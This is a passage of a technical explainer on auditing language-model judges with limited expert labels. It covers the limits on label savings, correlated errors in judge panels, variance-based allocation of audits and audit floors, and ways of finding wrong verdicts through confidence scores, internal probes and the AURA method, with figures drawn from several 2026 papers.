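Many everyday candidates are less accurate than the judge. In the running example, the invented judge agrees with the experts on 87% of replies and the chatbot is right on only 69%, so the assumption that the judge is no more accurate than the model does not hold. Dorner and colleagues give a more general limit for this case: a judge that makes ε times as many mistakes as the model can reduce the human review needed by at most a factor of 2/ε. Here the judge makes 130 mistakes to the chatbot's 310, so the limit is 4.8. The actual factor is only 1.9, because a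 judge can be fairly accurate overall and still leave much of the variance in the experts' verdicts unexplained.

Real data from a frontier judge look worse than this. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 4,530 answers about perovskite solar cells. The answers came from six retrieval systems, all using the much smaller model Qwen3-14B, and the reference answers came from a database of 45,441 device records. Without seeing the reference answers, Claude graded 84.9% of the answers correctly. But only 20.4% of the answers were correct, so failing every answer would have achieved 79.6%. The table below gives the largest possible label savings, calculated from the paper's error rates.

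| Judge | What the judge sees | r² | Largest saving factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Question and answer | 0.31 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Also the retrieved passages and query logs | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | The correct answer | 0.97 | about 30 |
| Qwen3-14B | Question and answer | 0.01 | 1.01 |

The bottom row shows a model grading its own answers, and its verdicts are nearly worthless. Claude also did worst on the best of the six systems, where precision would matter most. That system could query the database and was right 52.6% of the time, and Claude accepted 46.6% of its wrong answers. The largest saving in human review there is a factor of about 1.2.

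*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) offers an explanation for questions with a single right answer. It models a judge without a reference answer as solving the problem itself and comparing its result with the answer being graded, so its own ability limits its grading. Many of the solar-cell questions required totals or medians over a whole literature, which Claude could not work out from eight passages.

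An answer key removes that difficulty. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) used inexpensive models to grade open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Removing the detailed marking criteria made no measurable difference as long as the judges still had the official answer. Removing the official answer as well lowered a measure of agreement between judges from 0.888 to 0.628 and raised the average score by 7.4% of full marks. Lin had no human graders, so apart from checks with blank and official answer sheets, these results show whether the judges were consistent, not whether they were correct.

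A saving factor of 30 is therefore realistic where an answer key already exists, although part of the human work has then moved from grading to writing the key. The assumption behind the twofold limit is still reasonable for a frontier model on hard problems without a key, and expert time is usually scarcest for those outputs.

### When a corrected judge beats human review alone

The calibrated estimate can always fall back on the human labels if the judge is poor. The error-rate formula cannot, so it has a stricter test to pass. Lee and colleagues, in their ICML 2026 paper, compare two uses of the same human labels. A team can measure the judge's sensitivity (q₁) and specificity (q₀) with them and correct its pass rate, or it can simply average the labels. With many labels and unlimited free judge verdicts, correcting the judge gives the lower variance when

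θ(1 − θ) ≥ [ (1 − θ)·q₀(1 − q₀) + θ·q₁(1 − q₁) ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

The left side is the variance per label of human review alone, and the right side is that of the corrected judge. In the running example they are 0.214 and 0.231, which is why the error-rate formula was slightly worse than the audits alone.

The condition simplifies to A ≥ R, or r² ≥ ½, the same threshold as in the twofold limit. Under Dorner and colleagues' assumption, a judge's r² is at most ½, so the error-rate formula can at best match human review alone.

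A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs must be at least 85.4% accurate, even when the true pass rate is 50%, the most favourable case. A judge that is 90% accurate on both helps only if the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%.

Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies. Each comparison involved the model Alpaca-13B. None of the judges met the condition for any useful range of win rates, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier task, GPT-4.1-mini already met it. A team should therefore test the condition on its own task, with its own labels, before choosing this method.

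### Repeated calls and panels of judges

Since judge calls are cheap, a team may hope to raise r² by asking the same judge several times, or by asking several judges. Suppose a judge's score for an output is the expert's score plus a fixed error b plus random noise with variance s². The average of k calls then has a mean squared error of

b² + s²/k

Calling the judge more times reduces the noise in its scores but not its bias, b. Several methods for spending a judge-call budget reduce only the noise. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) send more calls to the outputs whose scores vary most from call to call. In their tests, this method needed about half as many calls as the closest practical alternatives to reach the same worst-case error. They measure that error against the judge's own long-run average score, since they assume that the noise averages to zero around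 the true score.

*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to judges with different prices and shows that each output needs only one judge, the one with the lowest price multiplied by variance. A judge that costs $0.01 per call with a variance of 0.04 beats one that costs $0.05 with a variance of 0.01, because five calls to the cheaper judge reduce its variance to 0.008 for the same $0.05. This result assumes that judges are unbiased, which the paper acknowledges is an idealisation that may be roughly right after calibration. If the cheaper judge is 0.1 too generous, its mean squared error after five calls is 0.018, and the more expensive judge becomes the better choice.

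Extra calls can also cost more than they save. If the chatbot company called its judge five times per reply, c_F would rise from 1 to 5. That would be worth the cost only if the extra calls cut R from 0.111 to about 0.038, which is unlikely if the judge mostly gives the same verdict each time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of repeated votes from Qwen3 models.

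Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard formula to convert such correlations into a number of independent votes. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With a correlation (φ) of 0.94, even an unlimited number of repeated votes is worth less than 1.07 independent ones. Using different models helps only a little. Kohli asked nine models from seven families to judge the logical relationship between sentences in 1,000 pairs, each labelled by 100 people. The average correlation between the models was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similarly correlated judges could be worth more than 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member.

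A panel reduces errors that are peculiar to one judge. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) analysed 350,000 scores and isolated each judge's tendency to favour particular systems. Averaging over more judges reduces that error, but judging more items does not. On MT-Bench items, a single judge drawn from six current models could not reach a conventional reliability threshold of 0.8 with any number of items, and five judges were needed. However, Anand's measure uses the judges' consensus as its target, so it cannot detect a bias they all share.

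Judges can agree unanimously and still have such a bias. In Kohli's main test, all nine judges chose the same label on 319 items, and on 9% of those items their label differed from the one most people had chosen. A team that sent its experts only the items the judges disagreed on would miss all of these errors.

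## Spreading a fixed number of audits across outputs

The savings above assumed uniform auditing, where every output has the same chance of an audit. A team can also keep the number of audits fixed and give some outputs a higher chance than others. This can easily reduce precision. When the company audited 10% of passes and 50% of fails, its estimate was less precise than uniform auditing would have given. There is a best split, and its gain over uniform auditing depends on how unevenly the judge's errors are spread.

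### Deriving the variance-based rule

Only one part of the variance formula for the weighted estimate depends on the choice of audit probabilities: the average of (Y − F)²/π. The company doesn't know Y when it sets π. It has to work with g, the expected squared residual among outputs that look alike before the audit, for example because they have the same judge score and topic. The problem is then to

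minimise E[g/π] while keeping E[π] = ρ

with every π between the audit floor and 1. In the November 2026 version of their paper, Ao and colleagues solve it as follows.

1. Put a price λ on each audit (unrelated to the λ in PPI++) and minimise E[g/π + λπ] instead.
2. This separates the problem, because each output's π now affects only its own term, g/π + λπ.
3. Set the derivative of that term to zero: −g/π² + λ = 0, so π = √(g/λ). The second derivative, 2g/π³, is positive for any g above zero, so this is a minimum.
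4. If √(g/λ) is below the floor, use the floor. If it is above 1, use 1. The term has a single low point, so the nearest permitted value is the best one.
5. Adjust λ until the average of π equals ρ. A higher price means fewer audits.

The audit probability should therefore be proportional to √g, clipped between the floor and 1. This is variance-based allocation, also called Neyman allocation after Jerzy Neyman, who published it for stratified surveys in 1934. A type of output with four times the expected squared residual should get twice the audit probability.

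Step 3 also gives a way to check an existing plan. The quantity g/π² measures how much one more audit of a given type would reduce the sum behind the variance. Under the best plan, it is the same for every type that isn't at a limit. Under the company's split, it was 0.10/0.1² = 10 for passes and 0.20/0.5² = 0.8 for fails, so one more audit of a pass would have reduced the sum more than 12 times as much as one more audit of a fail.

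If some audits take longer than others and the budget is a fixed number of reviewer hours, the same argument gives π proportional to √(g/c), where c is the time per audit. Other things being equal, a transcript that takes four times as long to review gets half the audit probability.

The rule minimises the error in one average. A team trying to find individual wrong verdicts needs a different rule, and a team that wants to choose a winner may need one too.

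### How much targeting helps

In the running example, 70 of the 700 passes and 60 of the 300 fails are wrong. With the uncalibrated judge score, g is 0.10 for passes and 0.20 for fails, so the audit probability should be √2 (about 1.41) times as high for fails as for passes. The table compares ways of allocating 220 audits.

| Audit probability of fails relative to passes | Passes, π | Fails, π | Standard error from auditing (points) |
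|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 25.9% | 12.9% | 2.46 |
| Equal (uniform) | 22.0% | 22.0% | 2.15 |
| 1.41 times (best) | 19.6% | 27.7% | 2.11 |
| Twice | 16.9% | 33.8% | 2.15 |
| 5 times | 10.0% | 50.0% | 2.63 |
| 10 times | 5.9% | 59.5% | 3.39 |

The best rule is only slightly better than uniform auditing, which would need just 226 audits to match it. Targeting some outputs too heavily loses much more information than the best rule gains. The company's 5-to-1 split made its 220 audits only as informative as 159 uniform ones.

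Auditing fail verdicts twice as often as pass verdicts gives the same precision as uniform auditing. Fail verdicts are wrong twice as often, so this plan makes π proportional to g instead of √g. The ratio g/π then equals E[g]/ρ for every output, which is also its average when π is ρ everywhere. Auditing in proportion to the judge's error rate therefore gives no gain in precision over uniform auditing.

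Where the limits on π don't bind, the best rule reduces E[g/π] from E[g]/ρ to (E[√g])²/ρ. The gain is large only if √g varies a lot between outputs. Suppose the company notices that 400 of the 700 passed replies answer routine questions, such as opening hours, and that only 4 of these are wrong. The other 300 passes contain the remaining 66 errors. The best rule now audits 7% of the routine passes, 33% of the other passes and 31% of the fails. The standard error falls to 1.79 points, and uniform auditing would need 288 audits to match it. Most of this gain comes from identifying in advance a large group of outputs on which the judge is almost always right.

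Ao and colleagues construct an extreme case in which nearly all of the judge's errors fall in a segment small enough to audit completely. E[g/π] can then be up to 1/ρ times as large under uniform auditing as under the variance-based rule, which is up to ten times at an audit rate ρ of 10%.

### Fixing the number of audits in each segment

These figures assume a separate random draw for each reply, so the numbers of audited passes and fails vary by chance. A company can avoid this variation by stratifying, or sorting the replies into segments and drawing a fixed number from each.

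Stratifying, or fixing the number of audits in each segment, reduces the error more here than changing how audits are split between passes and fails. If the company draws exactly 154 passes and 66 fails, which is 22% of each, the standard error is 1.98 points, compared with 2.11 for the best rule with separate draws. The average residual is −0.10 for audited passes and +0.20 for audited fails, so with separate draws, an unusually high number of audited fails pushes the estimate up even if the fails themselves are typical. Fixing the numbers removes this source of error and leaves only the variance of residuals around their segment's average, which is 0.09 for passes and 0.16 for fails. The corresponding figures with separate draws are 0.10 and 0.20.

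Calibrating the judge's score has the same effect, because it subtracts each segment's average residual. With either method, the ideal ratio between the audit probabilities becomes √(0.16/0.09), or 1.33. The company would audit 140 passes and 80 fails, for a standard error of 1.96. For this judge, a team should calibrate or stratify first. After that, how it splits the audits between passes and fails matters little.

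### Learning g from past audits

The company doesn't know g in advance, so Ao and colleagues estimate it as the audits come in. They sort outputs into bins by judge score and other recorded features, average the squared residuals of the audited outputs in each bin, and take the square root of each average. They then scale these values so that the average audit probability over recent outputs matches the target rate, and apply the floor and the cap of 1. If π has varied within a bin, the squared residuals need weights of 1/π, as in any other average of selected audits.

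A poor estimate of g makes the corrected average less precise but doesn't bias it, because the company still knows the π it used. The square root limits the effect of the mistake, since an estimate of g that is four times too high only doubles the audit probability relative to other bins. But when the possible gain is small, a moderate mistake is enough to eliminate it. If the company estimated from early audits that 5% of passes were wrong, when the true rate was 10%, it would audit fails twice as often as passes, and the corrected average would be only as precise as with uniform auditing.

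The March 2026 version of the paper tests the learned rule in simulations. In the main simulation, Ao and colleagues compare four candidates with true pass rates of 70%, 60%, 50% and 40%. The simulated judge score is the verified outcome plus 0.1 and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, cut off at 0 and 1. A judge call costs 1 unit and an audit costs 20, and each run continues until the procedure can identify the best candidate with confidence. Averaged over 20 trials, the total cost was 1,552 units with uniform auditing and 809 with the learned variance-based rule. The saving was 48–50% across three settings, in which the best candidate led the second by 10, 15 or 20 points. The gap between the learned rule and one given the true g was still about 20%.

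This simulated judge is unusually favourable. About half of its scores are exactly right, and the rule can identify many of them because failed outputs almost never score 1. Rounding each score to 0 or 1 would match the expert more than 99% of the time, so a calibrated score would leave almost nothing for audits to correct. It is not reasonable to expect a saving of half with a judge that confidently passes some bad replies.

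In a second simulation, half of the outputs had a residual variance of 0.25 and the other half 0.05, so the first half should be audited with 2.24 times the probability of the second. The average audit rate was the same for every rule. Knowing the two variances in advance reduced total cost by 21.2% compared with uniform auditing, but learning them during the run reduced it by only 7.8%. Ao and colleagues attribute the difference to the early part of the run, when the noisier half has not yet been identified. They say their simulation results are averages over 20 to 30 trials but don't give the exact number for this one.

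The 21.2% saving is hard to explain by better allocation alone. For these two segments, E[g] is 0.15 and (E[√g])² is 0.131, so even perfect knowledge of g can reduce E[g/π] by at most 13% at a fixed audit rate. The rest of the saving must come from chance or from the simulation's stopping rule, which is itself questionable.

Adaptive auditing helped less in other tests in the same paper. In another simulation with four candidates, it cost about 10% less than auditing at a fixed rate. In a test with live models, two models answered questions from a set of 14 mathematics problems, and the procedure had to find the better model. The table gives averages over 20 trials per rule; the last column is the product of the other two.

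| Rule | Outputs judged before stopping | Share audited | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 10% | 183 | 10.3% | about 19 |
| Fixed 30% | 93 | 32.7% | about 30 |
| Variance-based | 97 | 39.7% | about 39 |

All three rules chose the right model every time, but the variance-based rule used the most audits and stopped no sooner than the fixed 30% rule. Careful allocation made little difference because the two models had accuracies of 100% and about 7%.

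### Using a model's uncertainty scores

Estimating g in bins takes many past audits. A quicker alternative is to use a model's uncertainty about each output. Zrnic and Candès introduced this approach in 2024 as active statistical inference. They set π proportional to u, the model's estimate of how large its error will be, and scale u to fit the budget.

For numerical scores, they train a second model on historical data to predict the size of the first model's error. The two models should learn from separate data, because the first one's errors on its own training examples are misleadingly small. For yes-or-no outcomes, they use the probability p that the model gives to "yes":

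u = 2 × min(p, 1 − p)

The value of u is 1 when the model gives the two answers equal probability, and 0.02 when it is 99% sure of one. The team can keep the model fixed and draw all the audits at once, or go through the outputs one at a time and update the model as expert labels arrive.

Zrnic and Candès tested the method on data from public opinion research, census analysis and proteomics (the study of proteins). They report that it can use over 80% fewer labels than classical inference, which here means ignoring the model and averaging randomly chosen labels. The saving therefore comes from both using the model's predictions and choosing which items to label.

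For a pass/fail judge, setting the audit probability π proportional to u can be no better than auditing uniformly. The residual can only be −1, 0 or 1, so its size equals its square, and the expected size of the error is g, not √g. If p is accurate and the judge gives the more likely verdict, g is min(p, 1 − p), which is half of u. Setting π proportional to u then makes it proportional to g, which gives no improvement over uniform auditing. Setting π proportional to √u fixes this. For example, if one verdict has a 36% chance of being wrong and another has a 1% chance, the ratio of their u values is 36, but the best ratio of their audit probabilities is 6.

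A more common problem is that the uncertainty scores are wrong. Language models are often overconfident, and a confident mistake combines a large residual with a small π. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) includes an example that estimates a presidential candidate's approval rate from a Pew Research Center post-election survey. The model predicts each person's answer from demographic data, and the researchers deliberately trained it on a small dataset so that its uncertainty scores would be poor. Over 500 trials at each budget, uncertainty-based sampling was less precise than uniform sampling, and its performance varied much more.

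Their remedy is to mix the two rules. If w is the weight on uniform auditing, the simplest mixture is

π_mixed = (1 − w) × π + w × ρ

The average audit rate is ρ for any w. For the chatbot company, mixing its 10%/50% split equally with uniform auditing gives audit rates of 16% and 36% and lowers the standard error from 2.63 to 2.18 points. Setting w to 0.8 gives the best rule in the earlier table.

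To choose w, Li and colleagues estimate each output's squared error from historical data or an initial round of labels, then search for the w that minimizes the average of squared error divided by π. They prove that if this search finds the best w in large samples, the resulting estimate is at least as precise as with either rule alone. Because the squared-error estimates may be poor, the full method sets a limit on how wrong they could be and chooses the w with the best worst-case precision within that limit. A large limit moves the mixture towards uniform auditing. In the Pew example, this robust version was more precise than both uniform and uncertainty-based sampling, and its intervals achieved their intended 90% coverage. They also applied it to US data on age and income, and to texts that language models had scored for attributes such as political bias.

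*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) presents a method that learns the shape of the audit rule from data, whereas a mixture keeps the original rule's shape and only weakens it. OPAL fits a smooth curve that turns an uncertainty score into an audit probability, and chooses the curve that minimises the estimated variance within the budget. The curve can follow a square root, or flatten out where very high or very low scores are unreliable. The optimisation problem is convex, so a solver won't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

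OPAL can also target quantities other than a simple average. The main example uses CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, to compare how common an enlarged heart is in patients above and below 40. The measure is an odds ratio, where the odds are the share of patients with the condition divided by the share without it. The best allocation then depends on more than the model's errors. For the same expected squared error, π should be proportional to

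1 / (group's share of patients × μ × (1 − μ))

where μ is the share of the group with the condition. Suppose that 20% of patients are under 40 and 5% of them have an enlarged heart, compared with 15% of the older patients (again invented figures). A younger patient's X-ray would then deserve about 11 times the audit probability of an older patient's. The ratio would be higher still if the model made larger errors on younger patients, which the paper considers likely because existing models have probably learned mostly from older ones.

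Ma and Candès ran 500 repetitions at each of several labeling budgets between 10% and 20% of the X-rays. OPAL gave more precise estimates than sampling in proportion to uncertainty, uniform sampling with predictions, and labels alone. Without predictions, it would take nearly three times as many randomly chosen labels to match OPAL's precision. As with the 80% figure for active inference, much of that gain may come from the predictions rather than from the choice of X-rays to label. OPAL also has to estimate more than a fixed rule does, so a company with only a few dozen past audits has little data to fit a curve to.

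### What the audit floor buys and costs

All of these rules give low audit probabilities to outputs on which the judge seems reliable. This saves audits, but an error found on one of these outputs gets a large weight. At an audit probability of π = 0.05, a single error counts 20 times and moves the estimate for 1,000 replies by 2 percentage points. The audit floor, which is the minimum π, caps this weight at 1/floor.

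The floor matters most when g comes from past audits. In the example with 400 routine passes, 1% of them are wrong. If the company has already audited 88 similar replies, there is about a 40% chance that it found no errors. Its estimate of g for routine passes is then zero, and the rule assigns the whole segment the floor. The table shows the standard error of the next estimate, again with 220 audits, assuming the company knows g for the other replies. The last column shows the case where a product change has since raised the error rate among routine passes to 10%.

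| Audit floor | 4 of 400 routine passes wrong | 40 of 400 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.49 | 6.47 |
| 5% | 1.81 | 3.18 |
| 10% | 1.82 | 2.56 |
| 15% | 1.92 | 2.39 |
| 22% (uniform) | 2.15 | 2.43 |

With a floor of 1%, the estimate is less precise than under uniform auditing, even though the judge is right on 99% of the routine passes. The four remaining errors account for nearly two-thirds of the variance from auditing. A floor of 5% or 10% comes close to the 1.79 points the company could achieve if it knew g exactly. The 10% floor loses almost no precision in the normal case and gives much better protection if the judge gets worse.

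A floor takes audits away from the less reliable segments. A 10% floor uses 40 of the 220 audits on routine passes, compared with 28 under the ideal rule. A higher floor takes away more, and at 22% all segments are audited at the same rate. Mixing a rule half-and-half with uniform auditing automatically creates a floor at half the average audit rate, or 11% here.

A low floor also widens the intervals in Ao and colleagues' paper, which stay valid however often someone checks the results. The part of the width that comes from auditing depends on the floor, not on the audit probabilities actually used, so halving the floor roughly doubles that part even if every output's audit probability is far above the floor.

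## Finding the individual verdicts that are wrong

A team may care more about fixing wrong verdicts before anyone acts on them than about estimating an average. The expected number of errors found is the sum, over the audited outputs, of the chance that the judge is wrong on each. That sum is largest if the team ranks the outputs by this chance and audits from the top until the budget runs out. The team audits every output above the cutoff and none below it, so this rule needs neither the square root nor the random draw used to estimate an average. If a wrong pass does five times as much harm as a wrong fail, the team can multiply the chance of error by five for every pass before ranking.

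In the running example, 130 of the judge's 1,000 verdicts are wrong. Suppose the company ranks the replies by some warning sign, audits the top 100 and finds 52 errors. It has caught 52/130, or 40%, of all errors, and 52% of its audits have found one. (Machine-learning papers call these two measures recall and precision.)

| How the company picks 100 replies | Errors found | Share of all errors caught | Share of audits that find an error | Error rate among the other 900 |
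|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random (expected) | 13 | 10% | 13% | 13.0% |
| By the warning sign | 52 | 40% | 52% | 8.7% |
| Perfect ranking | 100 | 77% | 100% | 3.3% |

The last column follows from the others. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, give the identity:

error rate left = overall error rate × (1 − share of errors caught) / (1 − share of outputs audited)

Here that is 0.13 × 0.6/0.9 = 0.087. With a larger budget, the company catches more of the errors, but the share of its audits that find one usually falls as it works down the list.

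### Confidence and order swaps

The easiest warning sign to obtain is the judge's confidence, the probability it gives to its own verdict. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Jev, a commercial judge that returns a probability for each permitted label and writes no text. On 1,500 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark of chat, safety and reasoning, Jev chose the worse answer about 113 times. Only 24 of those errors had a confidence of 0.9 or more, so auditing the 345 verdicts below 0.9 would catch 79% of the errors, and about a quarter of the audited verdicts would be wrong. On JudgeBench, which has harder questions, auditing below the same cutoff would catch 88% of the errors but would mean checking 212 of 350 verdicts.

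The confidence cutoff has to suit the judge. On RewardBench, 21% of Jev's errors had a confidence of at least 0.9, compared with 41% of GPT-6's and 53% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. GPT-6's confidence is no less useful for ranking verdicts, because ranking depends only on their order. The usual measure of ranking, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong verdict is ranked as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. GPT-6 scored 0.89 on RewardBench and 0.91 on JudgeBench, compared with 0.88 and 0.75 for Jev.

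On some kinds of text, a judge's confidence is not a useful guide to which verdicts are wrong. When Li and colleagues asked Jev to spot false statements in 200 chatbot responses without any reference text, its average confidence was 0.91, but its AUROC was 0.498, about the level of chance. Writing style can also mislead Jev when it is confident. Among its confident verdicts on another benchmark, 1.5% were wrong when the better answer was written more elaborately, compared with 7.9% when the worse answer was.

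For judges that compare two answers, a team can also swap the order and ask again. If the judge now picks the other answer, one of its two verdicts must be wrong. Jev picked a different answer after the swap on 95 of the 1,850 RewardBench and JudgeBench pairs, but only 3 of those cases had a confidence of 0.9 or more, so a team that already audits low-confidence verdicts would learn little from the swap. Jev also made about 188 errors on these pairs in its first pass, so the swap would miss at least 93 of them, about half.

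### Disagreement between judges

A second judge could in principle expose errors that the first makes confidently. The team counts how many other judges disagree with each verdict and audits the most disputed ones first. But judges share many of their errors, as Kohli found with a panel of nine judges.

Two judges can both be wrong on an item even when one of them is very confident. Li and colleagues found 2,332 items on which Jev's confidence was 1. Jev was wrong on about 50 of these according to the benchmarks' labels, but GPT-6 and Jev were either both right or both wrong on all but 2 of the 2,332 items.

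In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had judges, including Jev, score essays, dialogues and answers against written criteria. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of seven datasets and had three inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek judge the same 84 cases. The three models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of their 252 verdicts (96.0%). If the errors were independent, the figure would have been 50.3%, based on how often each model gave that answer to other texts with the same criterion and human score. For Perplexity's Decider, a second model of Jev's type, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors.

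Some of the judge's apparent errors may not be real errors. On the datasets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed with each other. Li and colleagues had a person recheck 26 factual answers that both Jev and GPT-6 seemed to have misjudged, and the evidence did not support the benchmark's label for 24 of them. If several judges confidently reject an expert's score, a second expert is probably worth consulting.

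Other shared errors are clearly the judges' own mistakes. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with ones that conflicted with what the judges had learned in training. Every judge tested became much less accurate, often rejecting answers that matched the reference it had been given. If the chatbot company's refund policy differs from the usual one, all of its judges might mark the same correct replies as wrong, and there would be no disagreement to flag the error.

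### Signals from inside the model

A team that runs its own judge can also look at the numbers the model computes before it gives a verdict. Gulati and Wunder compared two ways of ranking the same answers. Three open models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) judged their own solutions to mathematics problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a harder collection.

The first ranking used p(YES), the judge's probability that the answer was correct, calculated as the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The second used a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. Just before the model gave its verdict, the researchers recorded the outputs of its attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of the text. They kept the 32 heads that best separated right from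 wrong answers in the training data, trained five small neural networks on those heads' outputs, and averaged the networks' scores.

The table shows each method's results when it picked 5% of the answers for review. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Model and dataset | Wrong answers overall | Errors caught, p(YES) | Errors caught, probe | Reviews that find an error, p(YES) | Reviews that find an error, probe |
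|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, GSM8K | 6.1% | 26% | 49% | 32% | 59% |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 8.1% | 31% | 40% | 50% | 65% |
| Llama, GSM8K | 17.8% | 12% | 23% | 43% | 82% |
| Gemma, MATH | 18.4% | 20% | 25% | 73% | 93% |
| Qwen, MATH | 27.0% | 16% | 17% | 85% | 92% |
| Llama, MATH | 49.4% | 8% | 10% | 79% | 100% |

The probe caught more errors in all six cases, and every 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. The small gain for Llama on MATH understates how well the probe did. Half of Llama's answers were wrong, so checking 5% of them could catch at most about 10% of the errors, and the probe reached that limit.

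At a 10% budget the probe was still ahead in all six cases, but only four of the differences were statistically clear. Its lead for Gemma and Qwen on GSM8K shrank as the budget grew, and at 20% neither difference was clear. (The intervals are not adjusted for making six comparisons.) For Qwen on GSM8K, the probe had a slightly lower AUROC than p(YES), 0.858 against 0.873, but caught 9 percentage points more of the errors at a 5% budget. AUROC alone would not have shown this gain because it gives equal weight to every budget from 0 to 100%, so a team should compare methods at the budget it has.

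The probe also had the advantage of training on about 7,000 labelled answers for each model and dataset, while p(YES) used none. A classifier trained on p(YES) and simple features of the text would have been a fairer comparison. For Llama, simple features such as word counts, digit counts and the size of the final number together ranked answers better than p(YES) on both datasets.

Probes trained on one dataset did worse on the other, and in five of six cases they ranked answers worse than p(YES) did. Numerical precision and the length limit changed along with the dataset, so the cause is unclear. The probe may also detect what the model treats as correct rather than what is correct. If so, it will miss the model's confident errors, just as p(YES) does. Gulati and Wunder did not test for this possibility.

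### AURA: combining signals with human checks

Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *AURA*, propose a method that combines several signals and updates them as people check cases. It works on pairs of answers. For each pair it keeps an estimate q of the probability that a person would agree with the judge's choice, and revises it in rounds:

1. A small neural network learns from the cases people have checked, and also from AURA's own most confident estimates. It gives each pair a score p.
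2. AURA forms a weighted sum u of four signals: the log-odds of p, how closely p matches the scores of similar pairs, whether the pair looks more like cases where people confirmed the judge or overruled it, and support carried over from the previous round. It then sets q = 1/(1 + e^−u). For checked cases q is simply 1 or 0.
3. If q is in an uncertain middle range, AURA moves it up when the pair is close to trusted cases and down when it is close to overruled ones.
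4. It picks the next cases for people.

Oddly, the second signal in step 2 rewards agreement with similar pairs even when all of their scores are low, so it restores some trust in clusters of verdicts that the network consistently rates as untrustworthy.

In step 4, AURA gives priority to pairs with q near ½, pairs likely to affect the network strongly, pairs unlike those already checked and pairs that have just received support in step 3. If q is 0.1, it reverses the verdict without asking anyone, so people don't simply get the most suspicious verdicts first. In a test on coding questions judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash, AURA reversed 164 of 2,820 verdicts and raised accuracy from 63.6% to 66.9%, which implies about 129 corrections and 35 new errors. Choosing the cases for people at random reduced the gain from 3.3 points to 2.8, so most of the benefit in this test came from the other steps.

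The main tests compared five judges with human preferences from MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. The questions covered coding, mathematics and facts, plus one mixed set from MT-Bench. For AURA, people checked 3.1–3.5% of the pairs. The baselines were five standard classifiers, such as random forests, trained on 3%, 20% or 80% of the labels. The table shows accuracy for AURA and the best baseline at each budget in four of the 16 settings.

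| Judge and questions | Judge alone | Best baseline, 3% | Best baseline, 20% | Best baseline, 80% | AURA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, coding | 63.9% | 62.5% | 63.9% | 64.1% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, mathematics | 62.4% | 63.7% | 65.5% | 66.8% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, MT-Bench | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 78.9% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, coding | 53.7% | 56.7% | 59.2% | 60.3% | 77.7% |

AURA beat every baseline trained on 3% or 20% of the labels in all 16 settings. When trained on 80% of the labels, a baseline beat AURA in two settings, GPT-5.4-mini on mathematics and (barely) GPT-5.4-mini on factual questions.

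These comparisons probably overstate AURA's advantage when the judge is strong. Its gains for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini were 2.4 to 3.6 points, about equal to the percentage of pairs that people checked. AURA uses the human answers for those pairs, and they seem to count towards its accuracy. Human answers apparently don't count towards the baselines' accuracy, because it could not be as low as 64% if people had corrected 80% of the verdicts. For GPT-5.4 on coding, using the human answers for the checked pairs and the best baseline for the rest would give about 93% accuracy.

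Human checks cannot explain the gains of 21 to 24 points for the two weak judges, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. But AURA's 78% with 279 labels is surprising, because classifiers using the same features and 7,107 labels reached 60%. The tests that removed one component at a time used only Gemini, so they don't show where the weak judges' gains come from. A team should try the method on its own labelled data before letting it reverse verdicts.

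### Adding a random sample

Auditing only the top of a ranked list cannot give an unbiased estimate of the overall error rate, however good the ranking is. The chatbot company found errors in 52% of the 100 replies it audited, but those were its most suspicious replies. Dividing the 52 errors by all 1,000 replies gives 5.2%, which leaves out the errors it didn't find. The true rate is 13%. Weighting by 1/π can't help, because the other 900 replies had no chance of being audited (π = 0). The company also can't work out what share of the errors it caught, because it doesn't know the total.

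Checking some kinds of cases more than others matters less for correcting verdicts than for measuring how often they are wrong. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, AURA raised accuracy from 73.75% to between 84% and 86%, whether people checked cases at random or concentrated on certain kinds. An error rate calculated from the concentrated checks could still be badly wrong.

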